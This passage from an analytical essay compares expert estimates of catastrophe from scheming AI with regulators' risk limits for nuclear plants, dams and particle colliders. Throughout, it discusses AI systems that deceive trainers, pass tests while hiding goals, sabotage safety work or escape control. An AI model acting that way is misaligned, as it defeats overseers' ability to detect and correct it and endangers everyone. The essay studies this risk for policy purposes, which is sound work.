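The nine qualities seemed to reduce to two underlying dimensions, which helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. The Pump Handle (2013), a public health blog, explains in an account of Slovic's work that experts judge risk by counting deaths and illness, while most people consider much more. According to HSE, this includes how well anyone understands the process, whether the danger is spread fairly, how far individuals can control their exposure and whether they chose it.

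HSE gives an example of these qualities outweighing a low risk of death. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, England. The historic risk of death from such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for hazards that could harm many people, such as explosives factories and nuclear plants. After a public consultation, the government introduced licences for adventure centres anyway. HSE explained that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take charge of young people.

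AI does badly on several of these qualities. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that AI "is obviously not understood and not under our perceived control". He was explaining why the public is concerned and did not say that the concern was justified. He thinks people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why they see flying as more dangerous than driving when it isn't. In *Risk within reason*, the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue that society often gives too much weight to unlikely but striking risks and to new technologies whose dangers are hard to estimate, and does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and poor diet. They add that spending on precautions can become extravagant when the people at risk don't pay for it. If they are right, a risk limit based on public feeling could waste money and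 lives.

How to answer an objection to a risk depends on the reason for it. Someone who believes that planes kill more travellers than cars is wrong, and better information should change her mind. But someone who knows the figures may still object to a danger that somebody else imposed on her for profit, and better statistics give her no reason to stop objecting. HSE warns that even a careful risk assessment contains judgments about what to count and how to value it, and that people who do not share those judgments may reject the result.

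The AI estimates are also harder to dismiss as overreaction, because many of the highest come from people who build the technology. Critics reply that these people are not neutral experts. Broad and Metz quote Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and knew the early movement at Oxford, as saying that too many thinkers interpret every event through a story more than a decade old.

Surveys let the public state their views on risk, which Starr's statistics did not, but a survey result is not consent from each person. A majority can approve of a plant that the people living next to it would refuse. The problem is greater for AI because American volunteers cannot speak for people in other countries who would bear the same risk. The volunteers would also have to judge an event that no one has experienced.

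### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE tried to combine what was useful in several ways of thinking about risk. It identified three pure criteria in the work of regulators and found that each one failed when applied alone:

- An equity criterion gives every person a right to some level of protection, usually through an upper limit. HSE thought it could push regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at excessive cost.
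- A utility criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. It has no upper limit, so it could permit a very high risk if the benefit were large enough, and it leaves out moral objections.
- A technology criterion requires the best available controls. Taken literally, it would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a drug factory.

HSE fitted these criteria into the three-part test it had devised for nuclear power, and now called the test's regions unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Equity dominates in the unacceptable region, so the operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. In the other two regions, HSE mainly weighs costs against benefits. An operator in the tolerable region must keep checking whether new knowledge or techniques allow further reductions, and even one in the broadly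 acceptable region must take any reasonable precaution that becomes available. HSE's inspectors still use this approach, and the idea of tolerable risk is central to ONR's decisions.

HSE based the boundaries on risks people already ran. In 1992 it observed that a yearly risk of death of about one in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. HSE made this the upper limit for workers and set the limit for the public ten times lower, at one in 10,000. Workers are paid for the risk and can look for another job, while people living nearby have neither advantage. The public limit also happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a yearly limit of one in 100,000 for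 the public. HSE kept its general limit but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, because designers could broadly achieve it.

HSE says that society as a whole can tolerate a risk without everyone agreeing to it. It also recognises that the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit, as when a dam endangers people in the valley below and supplies people who live further away. HSE therefore left it to Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks. People who object can give evidence to an inquiry or vote for a different government, and the regulator can refuse a licence.

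Critics say that schemes like this reduce a complicated dispute to one number, which officials can use to justify a decision they have already made. HSE answers that its figures are guidelines, that public concern can override them, and that most industries already do much better than the limits. It can also cite Britain's bans on 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, because nobody could reliably control exposure to it, and on certain lead work for people under 18, largely because the public objected. HSE concedes that such bans are rare, so critics have some reason to doubt how often the upper region has any effect.

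The weak point for AI is that a national government can refuse only the risks created within its own borders. Britain can refuse a reactor at Hinkley Point, but HSE noted in 1992 that it could not include France's many reactors in its calculations, although an accident at some of them could affect southern Britain. It treated this as an existing risk that Britain accepted. Most countries are in a similar position with AI companies in the United States and China. Banning a product at home does not reduce a country's exposure to a catastrophe that begins abroad.

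### Accidents that kill many people at once

Finally, a single large disaster alarms society more than the same number of separate deaths. As the Bureau of Reclamation points out, more than 100 people may die on American roads in a day, and most people will not hear of any of them. An airliner crash that killed 100 would be international news. Some limits, including the Bureau's own for dams, reflect this difference by allowing a lower probability for accidents that would kill more people.

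For large industrial sites, HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames, where HSE had studied the danger to the surrounding population. After improvements to the site and discussion in Parliament, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. That political decision about one existing site became the reference point for others. HSE cautions that the figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit dam failures or crowd crushes.

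HSE also thought the limit should depend on whether society had a choice about the risk. London cannot avoid the Thames, and the designers of its flood barrier aimed for less than a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a freak tide would overtop it. HSE suggested that society could reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which it was free to refuse. For the same reason, the Australian National Committee on Large Dams sets a limit for new dams ten times stricter than for existing ones. Many old dams cannot reach modern standards, and the owner's only other option may be to abandon them, while a dam that has not been built is easier to refuse. By this reasoning, AI systems more capable than people should face the stricter limit that regulators apply to new projects, unless competition has removed the choice.

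The standard objection to treating large accidents more strictly is that each victim loses the same amount whether she dies alone or with 99 others. A government that spends its budget on preventing one rare disaster with 100 deaths may neglect small accidents that kill 200 people in total. Defenders of the stricter treatment reply that large accidents do harm beyond the deaths themselves. HSE worries that the public would stop trusting both the company and the regulator, even if the precautions had been good. The dam authorities in New South Wales say that an accident killing more than 1,000 people might cost so much that the federal government would have to step in, and the Bureau mentions the psychological effect of many deaths on a community.

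These extra harms all fall on survivors. They are reasons to fear a burst dam more than 1,000 car crashes, but they don't apply to human extinction, which would leave nobody to grieve, lose trust or pay for repairs. The case for a strict limit on extinction risk has to rest on the loss of everyone alive and of any later generations. The other kind of AI catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control, would leave survivors with no chance to put things right.

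### Why the reasons point to a stricter limit

Exposure to AI risk is involuntary, and the harm could be irreversible. Both are reasons for a stricter limit than the industries use. The industrial limits already take involuntary exposure into account, but a reactor's neighbour can move away, take part in an inquiry or claim compensation after an accident. Nobody can move away from a global catastrophe, and most of the people at risk cannot vote in the countries where developers work. The industries also rely on being able to recover from a failure, study it and tighten the rules, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island. That would not be possible after an irreversible AI catastrophe.

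When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE's convention is to assume that it will happen and concentrate on the consequences, especially if they are serious or irreversible. Under that rule, disagreement over the probability of scheming would call for more caution. But HSE expects companies to guard only against reasonably foreseeable dangers. People who take the experts' credences seriously will say that catastrophe from scheming meets this test, while those who consider it pure speculation will disagree.

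None of the five reasons implies a numerical risk limit for AI, and the size of AI's benefits could be a reason to accept more risk. The table lists the conditions behind the industrial limits and whether AI development meets them.

| Condition | Reason that depends on it | Does AI development meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The activity brings benefits that people want | Background risk; ALARP | Meets it, although people dispute how large the benefits will be |
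| The added risk is small beside comparable risks | Background risk | Disputed: some sceptics put it near zero, and some researchers put it above 10 percent |
| The people at risk share the benefits | Background risk; ALARP | Disputed: the benefits could reach everyone, but nobody has guaranteed it |
| People chose the risk or could avoid it | Starr's study | Fails: people who never use AI would still be at risk |
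| Past accidents show what society accepts | Starr's study | Fails: there is no record of AI catastrophes |
| People can judge the risk well enough to say what they would accept | Psychometric studies | Disputed: experts themselves disagree widely |
| A public body can refuse on behalf of everyone at risk | ALARP | Fails: a government can stop developers only within its own reach |
| Operators can measure the risk and keep reducing it | ALARP | Disputed: safeguards may help, but a scheming system could pass its tests |
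| Society is free to do without the activity | Aversion to large accidents | Disputed: some developers say that rivals would build it anyway |
| Society recovers and learns from an accident | All five | Fails for extinction or permanent loss of control, though not for smaller accidents |

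## How large is the gap once scheming estimates are in the same units?

Carlsmith's 25 percent and Britain's one in a million a year are probabilities of different events, and only the British figure has a period attached, so the ratio between them, 250,000, means very little. To compare them, one has to estimate how likely a schemer is to cause a catastrophe and then choose a period over which to spread the risk.

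Putting scheming estimates in the same units as the risk limits shrinks the gap a great deal. Under one mid-range set of guesses, the risk from scheming is about five times Britain's upper boundary for risk to the public and 500 times the lower one. Rules that get stricter as the number of deaths rises can widen the gap again, to a factor of billions.

### What each estimate is a probability of

Carlsmith's estimate of about 25 percent applies only to an AI system that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, including the fact that its developers are training it. The developers must also have used ordinary methods, first teaching the system to predict text and then adjusting it with human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks. The estimate is the chance that such a system does well in training in substantial part because this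 will help it, or other AI systems, gain power later.

The figure therefore leaves out the chance that nobody builds such a system, or that advanced AI systems do not have goals in this sense. Someone who thinks the conditions have an 80 percent chance of holding, and that scheming is impossible otherwise, would put the overall chance at 20 percent. The figure also assumes that developers take no special precautions. Carlsmith thought they might reduce the risk fairly simply, for example by training on shorter tasks. But he expected the risk to rise with more powerful systems, which would have a better chance of escaping.

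Carlsmith weighed two considerations to reach this figure. Many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, because it can get more of what it wants, whether paperclips or staples, by passing its training and gaining power afterwards. The goals that would make it perform well without scheming are fewer and more specific. But a schemer has to do extra thinking to plan ahead, watch for opportunities and keep its deception consistent, which may hurt its performance. He thought none of the arguments for scheming was very strong, and by the time of his 2024 talk he had lowered his estimate to about 20 percent.

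Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, estimated a chance of about 25 percent that the first AI systems capable of making top human experts obsolete will be scheming. He also thought that if scheming does become a big problem, there is a 45 percent chance that nobody will find unmistakable evidence of it before AI is very powerful.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a forum post, gives the lowest of these estimates, about 15 percent for the first systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. Its author might have guessed about 25 percent in 2022. The estimate fell because of models such as DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models have room to plan a deception and know a lot about how AI training works, yet their reasoning in ordinary training contains no trace of scheming. The post's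 main explanation is that they learned to reason from human text, in which people who try hard to solve a maths problem are rarely plotting against anyone, and that later training changes this only slightly. One commenter objected that an OpenAI model had reasoned at great length about how its trainers would score it. The author replied that such examples came from tests designed to provoke this behaviour, and agreed to limit the claim to regular training.

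The 15 percent estimate allows for precautions that developers might take, while Carlsmith's 25 percent does not, so the two researchers may disagree by less than 10 percentage points. The post still describes 15 percent as high and supports a prohibition on superintelligence.

| Who | When | What the estimate is a probability of | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | November 2023 | A system that meets his conditions is a schemer | About 25 percent | None |
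| Carlsmith | February 2024 | The same | About 20 percent | None |
| Greenblatt | January 2025 | The first AI systems able to make top human experts obsolete are schemers | About 25 percent | None |
| *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* | By November 2025 | The first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold are schemers, allowing for precautions | About 15 percent | None |
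| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans, by any route | Above 10 percent | The next decade |

Hubinger's is the only estimate in the table with a time period. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he also said that existing models pose a "low" risk, so his concern is with systems that companies haven't built yet. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has similarly put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and that Elon Musk has said up to 20 percent.

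Hubinger's figure can still be compared with the scheming estimates as a rough check. If the chance of scheming is 25 percent and scheming alone produces a 10 percent chance of extinction, then a schemer must have a 40 percent chance of killing everyone. Anyone who finds 40 percent too high has to conclude that much of the danger comes from sources other than scheming or that Hubinger's figure is too high.

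### From scheming to catastrophe

For scheming to cause a catastrophe, three things have to happen. Multiplying their probabilities gives the overall chance, as long as each one takes the previous steps as given:

1. The system is a schemer. Carlsmith's original estimate gives 0.25.
2. The schemer acts against people, for example by sabotaging its developers' safety work or trying to escape their control. As an illustration, take 0.2.
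3. The attempt succeeds and causes a catastrophe. As an illustration, take 0.1.

The result is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent. Nobody has measured the last two values, which only illustrate the calculation.

A schemer might never act. In Carlsmith's example, GPT-6 is a schemer but only GPT-8 is strong enough to escape, so GPT-6 may gain little unless it can influence GPT-8's goals. Training might also change a schemer's goals despite its efforts to protect them. Carlsmith compared this to a man recruited by a trillionaire to stack bricks in the desert for a million years, who plans to spend his pay on fighting malaria. A machine adjusts his brain according to how well he stacks, and by the end he may care mainly about bricks. The developers could also catch the schemer before it acts.

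Whether an attempt succeeds depends heavily on the system's abilities. A system slightly more capable than its developers might fail because they watch it closely and can shut it down. But Axios reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. For superintelligence, his view would put the third value far above 0.1.

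The last two values also depend on each other. A patient schemer would wait until it was likely to win, so it would act less often but succeed more often. If it acted with probability 0.05 and then succeeded with probability 0.8, the total would be 1 percent, twice the first result. An estimate that assumes schemers will rarely act and will usually fail when they do therefore needs a separate reason for each assumption.

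Different guesses lead to very different totals:

- With a 15 percent chance of scheming, a 5 percent chance that a schemer acts and a 1 percent chance that it succeeds, the total is 0.0075 percent.
- With 25, 80 and 50 percent, it is 10 percent.

The higher total is more than 1,300 times the lower one. The choice between 15 and 25 percent for scheming accounts for less than a factor of two. The rest comes from the last two steps, for which published estimates are much harder to find.

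The chain covers only scheming. Carlsmith pointed out that a system that cares only about its score in training might also deceive people, or even try to escape, if this would raise its score, so the total risk from AI is higher than the result of the chain. That risk also rises with the number of systems, although nobody knows how quickly. Ten systems that each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would have a combined chance of about 4.9 percent. If developers all used the same training methods, either all of their systems or none of them might be schemers, and the combined chance would be closer to 0.5 percent.

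### Spreading the risk over time

Industrial limits usually apply to a year of operation, so comparing them with the 0.5 percent requires a time period for that figure too. If it covers ten years, the risk is about 0.05 percent a year, or one in 2,000. Simple division is accurate enough for risks this small. For larger risks, the calculation has to use the chance of getting through every year safely. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, because a 98.95 percent chance of safety each year gives about a 90 percent chance of safety over all ten.

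The choice of ten years is arbitrary and greatly affects the annual figure. If the whole 0.5 percent risk fell in the first year after deployment, the risk in that year would be 0.5 percent. Spread evenly over 50 years, it would be 0.01 percent a year. So a developer could bring almost any one-off risk below an annual limit by choosing a long enough period.

Another option is to convert the industrial limits into totals over time. A reactor that ran for 40 years exactly at the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 a year would have about a 0.4 percent chance of core damage over that period. This is close to the 0.5 percent from the chain, although most people living nearby would survive core damage.

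HSE's boundaries of one in 10,000 and one in a million a year fit extinction more naturally, because the annual probability of extinction is also the risk of death it adds for each person. They would be less suited to a loss of human control that left survivors, because they cover only deaths.

### Running the calculation backwards

The two invented values are the weakest part of the chain. We can avoid them by starting from the limit and calculating how unlikely the last two steps would have to be to meet it.

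A limit of one in 10,000 a year allows a total risk of 0.1 percent over ten years. Dividing this by a 25 percent chance of scheming gives 0.4 percent, so a developer who accepts both numbers has to show that a schemer would have less than a one in 250 chance of acting against people and succeeding. Under a limit of one in a million a year, that chance would have to be below 0.004 percent, or one in 25,000. If a schemer had a one in five chance of acting, its attempt would have to succeed less than 2 percent of the time under the looser limit and less than 0.02 percent under the stricter one.

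The exact estimate of scheming makes little difference. At 10 percent, a schemer's chance of acting and succeeding would have to be below 1 percent to meet the looser limit and below 0.01 percent to meet the stricter one. Even a sceptic who put scheming at 1 percent would need that chance to be below 10 percent and 0.1 percent for the two limits. That sceptic could plausibly argue that AI meets the looser limit of one in 10,000, but would still need strong evidence that it meets the stricter limit of one in a million.

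Developers can also work on lowering the last two probabilities without settling the argument over the 25 percent estimate. Carlsmith mentioned one way to do this, research on controlling schemers, which aims to prevent AI systems from escaping or taking over even if they are scheming.

### Russell's factors

Stuart Russell has put numbers on the gap at least twice, and the highest is 500 times the lowest.

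In the late 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth quotes Russell as starting from an acceptable risk of nuclear meltdown of one in 10 million a year. Russell reasoned that the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The interview also gives estimates of AI catastrophe from three company heads, ranging from 10 percent (Sundar Pichai of Google) to 25 percent (Amodei). Dividing these total probabilities by Russell's extinction limits gives factors of 10 million to 250 million, far more than he claimed.

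A risk of 0.1 percent a year matches both ends of Russell's range, since it is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. A 10 percent risk spread over a century is about 0.1 percent a year, so he may have had a similar calculation in mind, although he is not quoted as giving a period. Spread over a decade, the same 10 percent would be about 1 percent a year, ten times further above his limits.

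In February 2026, according to Mint (2026), he said "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", apparently meaning 10 million to 50 million. He cited the same nuclear limit of one in 10 million a year, company estimates of 10 to 20 percent, and a figure of 60 or 70 percent that he had heard from engineers. These numbers do not produce his range. Ten percent is 1 million times the nuclear limit, and 70 percent is 7 million times. Even certain extinction would be only 10 million times the limit.

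The range is correct if the limit is one in 100 million, the looser of the two he had proposed for extinction. A 10 percent probability is then 10 million times the limit, and 50 percent is 50 million times. But this compares a total probability with a yearly limit. Spread over ten years, 10 percent is about 1 percent a year and 50 percent is about 6.7 percent a year, which lowers the factors to about 1 million and 7 million.

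So the mismatch of units exaggerated the gap by a factor of seven to ten, which is small beside a millionfold gap. Russell's choice of limit makes a bigger difference, because his one in 10 million a year is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage. The next table spreads each AI figure over ten years and shows how far it exceeds four possible limits.

| AI figure | Risk per year | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in a million | Limit of 1 in 10 million | Limit of 1 in 100 million |
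|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming, low guesses (0.0075 percent in total) | 0.00075 percent | 13 times below the limit | 7.5 times | 75 times | 750 times |
| Scheming, middle guesses (0.5 percent) | 0.05 percent | 5 times | 500 times | 5,000 times | 50,000 times |
| Hubinger's minimum for extinction by any route (10 percent) | About 1 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times | 100,000 times | 1 million times |
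| Russell's engineers, any route (60 to 70 percent) | About 10 percent | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | 1 million times | 10 million times |

Russell's largest factors depend on both the highest estimates of AI risk and one of the strictest limits, neither of which is specific to scheming. With the middle guesses for scheming and his own extinction limits, the gap is a factor of 50,000 to 500,000.

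### Counting the number of deaths

Russell made his limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for a meltdown. A rule that counted every death equally would require a much stricter limit. If a meltdown killed 100 people, for example, extinction would kill 80 million times as many, so its limit would have to be 80 million times stricter to keep the average number of deaths per year the same.

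The Bureau of Reclamation's chart follows a rule like this for dam failures that would kill between 10 and 1,000 people, allowing an average of 0.001 deaths a year. Extending the rule to all 8 billion people alive gives a limit of 0.001 ÷ 8 billion, or one in 8 trillion a year. The middle guesses for scheming exceed that limit by a factor of 4 billion. If the line instead stays flat at one in a million, as the Bureau draws it for more than 1,000 deaths, they exceed it by a factor of 500. The choice of severity rule can therefore change the gap by a factor of 8 million, even if the scheming estimates stay the same.

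The Bureau uses its chart to help decide which of its dams to repair, and did not design it for risks of human extinction. Even after the worst cases on the chart, the country could rebuild. Extending the slope to extinction assumes that killing everyone is exactly 8 million times as bad as killing 1,000 people, and dam safety provides no evidence about whether that is right.

A limit of one in 8 trillion a year would also work as a ban in practice, because no developer could show that an AI system met it. That rate means one event in a period several hundred times the age of the universe, and an argument that a risk is that small is more likely to contain a mistake than the event is to happen. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on estimating very small risks with very high stakes, describes a safety analysis for particle accelerators that took around 30 steps. If each step had a one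 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

### Kent's limits for global catastrophes

Long before the debate about scheming, physicists had to decide how small a risk of destroying the Earth was acceptable. Around 1999, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it consumed the planet. The physicists who reviewed the danger had strong theoretical reasons to think it was impossible. They also calculated upper bounds on the risk, using the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or turned ordinary stars into strange matter.

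One group's main bound on the risk was one in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied this by the world's 6 billion people to get an average of up to 120 deaths. Another group's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Since societies usually treat one large disaster as at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, he thought they should not accept an equivalent chance of killing everyone. The head of a panel that reviewed the risk for CERN, the European physics laboratory, reportedly called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

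The physicists also made a mistake about time. The group with the bound of one in 50 million wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million decades, so a risk at the bound in each decade would add up to about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. The group treated a small risk per decade as if it would stay small however many decades passed, whereas Russell compared a total risk with an annual limit.

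Kent then worked out what limit would match existing policy. British rules for radioactive waste capped the risk of an accident that might kill about five people at one in a million a year, an average of 0.000005 deaths a year. Applying the same average to an event that kills all 6 billion people gives a limit of roughly one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) a year. This is more than 100 times stricter than the extended dam rule, mainly because the waste rules allow fewer expected deaths.

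Kent also considered people not yet born. If Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for 100 years, destroying it now would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times his earlier count, so the limit would fall to one in 10²² a year. He admitted that this calculation was crude and controversial, but pointed out that the same British waste rules gave future people at least as much protection as people alive now.

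| Rule for extinction | Limit per year | Excess for scheming, middle guesses |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper boundary for one person's risk | 1 in 10,000 | 5 times |
| Bureau of Reclamation's line, kept flat | 1 in a million | 500 times |
| The asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 500,000 times |
| Bureau of Reclamation's 0.001 deaths a year, extended | 1 in 8 trillion | 4 billion times |
| Kent, counting people alive | Well below 1 in 10¹⁵ | Over 500 billion times |
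| Kent, counting future people as well | Well below 1 in 10²² | Over 5 billion billion times |

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an asteroid test, which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at about one in a billion a year, but he was not persuaded by the test. He wrote that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the risk would get little sympathy for saying that the deaths were few compared with natural deaths. He added that the asteroid risk is avoidable, since people could develop ways to deflect an asteroid.

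One wartime risk limit needs no conversion, because it is also a total for a single undertaking. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists considered whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The 0.5 percent from the chain is about 1,700 times higher. But Compton's figure is weak evidence of what anyone should accept. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and Kent could find no calculation supporting it.

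Kent's method needs some adjustment before it applies to AI. He was judging upper bounds on a risk that might well be zero, and he thought people should proceed on a bound alone only if they would accept a risk as high as the bound. The scheming estimates are best guesses, so an upper bound on the same risk would be higher, which would widen the gap. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, an earlier paper on the collider, he warned that scientists are used to dismissing ideas with a 1 percent chance of being right, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the outcome could be a global catastrophe.

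An obvious objection is that such strict limits would stop far more than colliders, and perhaps make ordinary life impossible. Kent answered "Maybe", but he wanted to see specific examples before giving up on the limits, and he thought further theoretical research could almost certainly have tightened the bounds for Brookhaven before the experiment began. Others told him that people often take risks for pleasure, so they do not live as if survival were all that mattered. He replied that preserving lives is the value most people share, and that a policy on extinction built on any other value would need a consensus that did not exist. He partly accepted a further objection, that his calculation included the harms of an experiment but none of its benefits.

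Kent cared more about how institutions set a limit than about the exact number. He wanted them to agree on one before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. At Brookhaven, one group had described a risk of about one in 10,000 of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it. By then the US government had approved the collider, based partly on the group's original report, and as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reconsider.

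## Is an expert's 25 percent the same kind of number as a regulator's one in a million?

The two numbers are different kinds of probability, even when they are expressed in the same units. Engineers usually reach a figure like one in a million by combining observed failure rates, while Carlsmith reached 25 percent by weighing arguments about a system that nobody has built. A critic can fairly object that this compares a measurement with a guess, though the objection understates how much judgment goes into the industrial figures, and some accidents have happened several times as often as the estimates implied. These industries also expect anyone who wants to run a dangerous machine to show first that it is safe.

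### How engineers arrive at a small number

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the NRC, describes it as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The analysts list the events that could disturb a reactor, such as a leak, a fire or an earthquake, and follow each one until the core is either safe or damaged. For each safety system that has to work, they draw a fault tree, which works back from the system's failure to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

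Suppose that a reactor loses its electricity supply from the grid, which it needs to run its cooling pumps. Siu and colleagues use a frequency of 5 in 100 a year as an example, or once in 20 years on average. The plant has two emergency diesel generators. The other figures here are invented:

1. In 1,000 test starts, generators of this type failed 20 times. The chance that one fails when the crew needs it is therefore 0.02.
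2. If the two generators fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
3. A single problem, such as contaminated fuel, could also stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that its chance is 0.001. Either route leaves the plant without power, so the two chances add up to 0.0014.
4. The crew has a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and fails to do so one time in ten.
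5. The frequency of core damage by this route is 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1, or 7 in a million a year.

A full assessment adds up thousands of such sequences. In this one, the common-cause failure accounts for more than two thirds of the total but has the least data behind it. Analysts can test a generator 1,000 times, but a fault that stops two at once is rare, so they have to rely more on judgment to estimate it. The first comprehensive assessment of reactors, which the NRC published in 1975, drew attention to common-cause failures and human error. It also found that small pipe breaks could matter more than the large ones that designers had planned for.

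### How a researcher arrives at 25 percent

There are no failed schemers to count, so a researcher has to judge how strong the arguments are. Carlsmith weighed the arguments on each side and chose a number that seemed to fit. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes how this process looks to a newcomer. He divides the debate into layers: the immediate objections, the usual replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. His own main objection used to be that an AI system would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He later placed his objections in the bottom layer, and he still considers himself far too uncertain to argue for a position.

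Two careful people can work through the same layers and reach different numbers, because the method doesn't determine how much weight an argument deserves. Critics can challenge Carlsmith's 25 percent only with another argument, whereas they can ask to see the test log behind the fault tree's 0.02.

### Ignorance and chance

If a trick coin has either two heads or two tails and you do not know which, you should give heads a 50 percent chance, as you would with an ordinary coin. After one toss of the trick coin, you know how it will always land, but no amount of study will let you predict the ordinary coin's next toss. Engineers call the uncertainty about the ordinary coin aleatory, because it comes from variation in the process itself, and the uncertainty about the trick coin epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge.

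Scheming looks more like the trick coin. A particular way of training a system may produce schemers reliably or hardly ever, and the 25 percent may mostly reflect that nobody knows which. Research could move the estimate close to zero or close to 100 percent. A reactor's one in a million describes a known machine whose parts engineers have tested for decades, so more study should change it only slightly. On this view, a limit designed for known machines does not apply to the expert's credence. A regulator who rejected an AI system because of that credence would be acting on a gap in knowledge, which is a reason to fund research and not evidence that the system is dangerous.

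This objection is right that the 25 percent does not mean that one in four systems will be schemers, and that research is very valuable. But the decision is no safer until that research is done. Someone who has to bet her life on a single toss faces the same odds with a fair coin as with a trick coin when she doesn't know which side it favors, though the trick coin gives her a good reason to examine it first. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, argues that engineers' probabilities and those for AI differ only in degree. The engineers who warned against that launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, since doing nothing is also a choice.

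Research might also fail to remove our ignorance about scheming in time, a problem that doesn't arise with a coin toss. Greenblatt thought this failure almost as likely as not if scheming becomes a big problem.

The industrial figure is also less like a measurement than the objection assumes. Siu and colleagues write that a risk assessment states what people currently know rather than predicting the future. In their example, an assessor puts 90 percent probability on a core-damage frequency between one in a million and one in 10,000 a year. With a commonly used distribution, the middle value is one in 100,000 and the average, which the NRC compares with its guidelines, is 2.7 in 100,000. That average summarises one assessor's degrees of belief, although most of the inputs come from counted failures. The assessor's 90 percent range covers a factor of 100, which is still much narrower than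 the range of guesses for catastrophe from scheming.

### What testing cannot show

Software makes the idea of a known machine harder to defend. Pumps wear out, so engineers can run many of them and count the failures. Software does not wear out, and any mistake in it is there from the start and causes trouble only when a certain input reaches it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) asked how long testing would take to show that a life-critical program has no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

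A tester running one copy of a program that fails once in ten billion hours would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10 copies, which Butler and Finelli thought was about the most that budgets would allow, the wait is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. At the FAA's looser limit of one failure in a billion hours, 10,000 copies would take about 11 years. Even then, one failure is too few to establish a rate with any confidence. It does not help much to fix mistakes as they appear and predict the final version's reliability from the trend. In the six programs they examined, finding the last mistake that mattered would have taken tens of thousands of years or more.

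Engineers protect against hardware failure by installing spares, so designers proposed doing the same for software. Separate teams would write three versions of a program, and the computer would act on the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, two of the three will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each handled a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

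Testers can also miss the connection between the versions, even in a long test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, conclude that the versions were independent, and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. A developer that used one AI system to check another would run a similar risk, because similar training could give both the same flaw.

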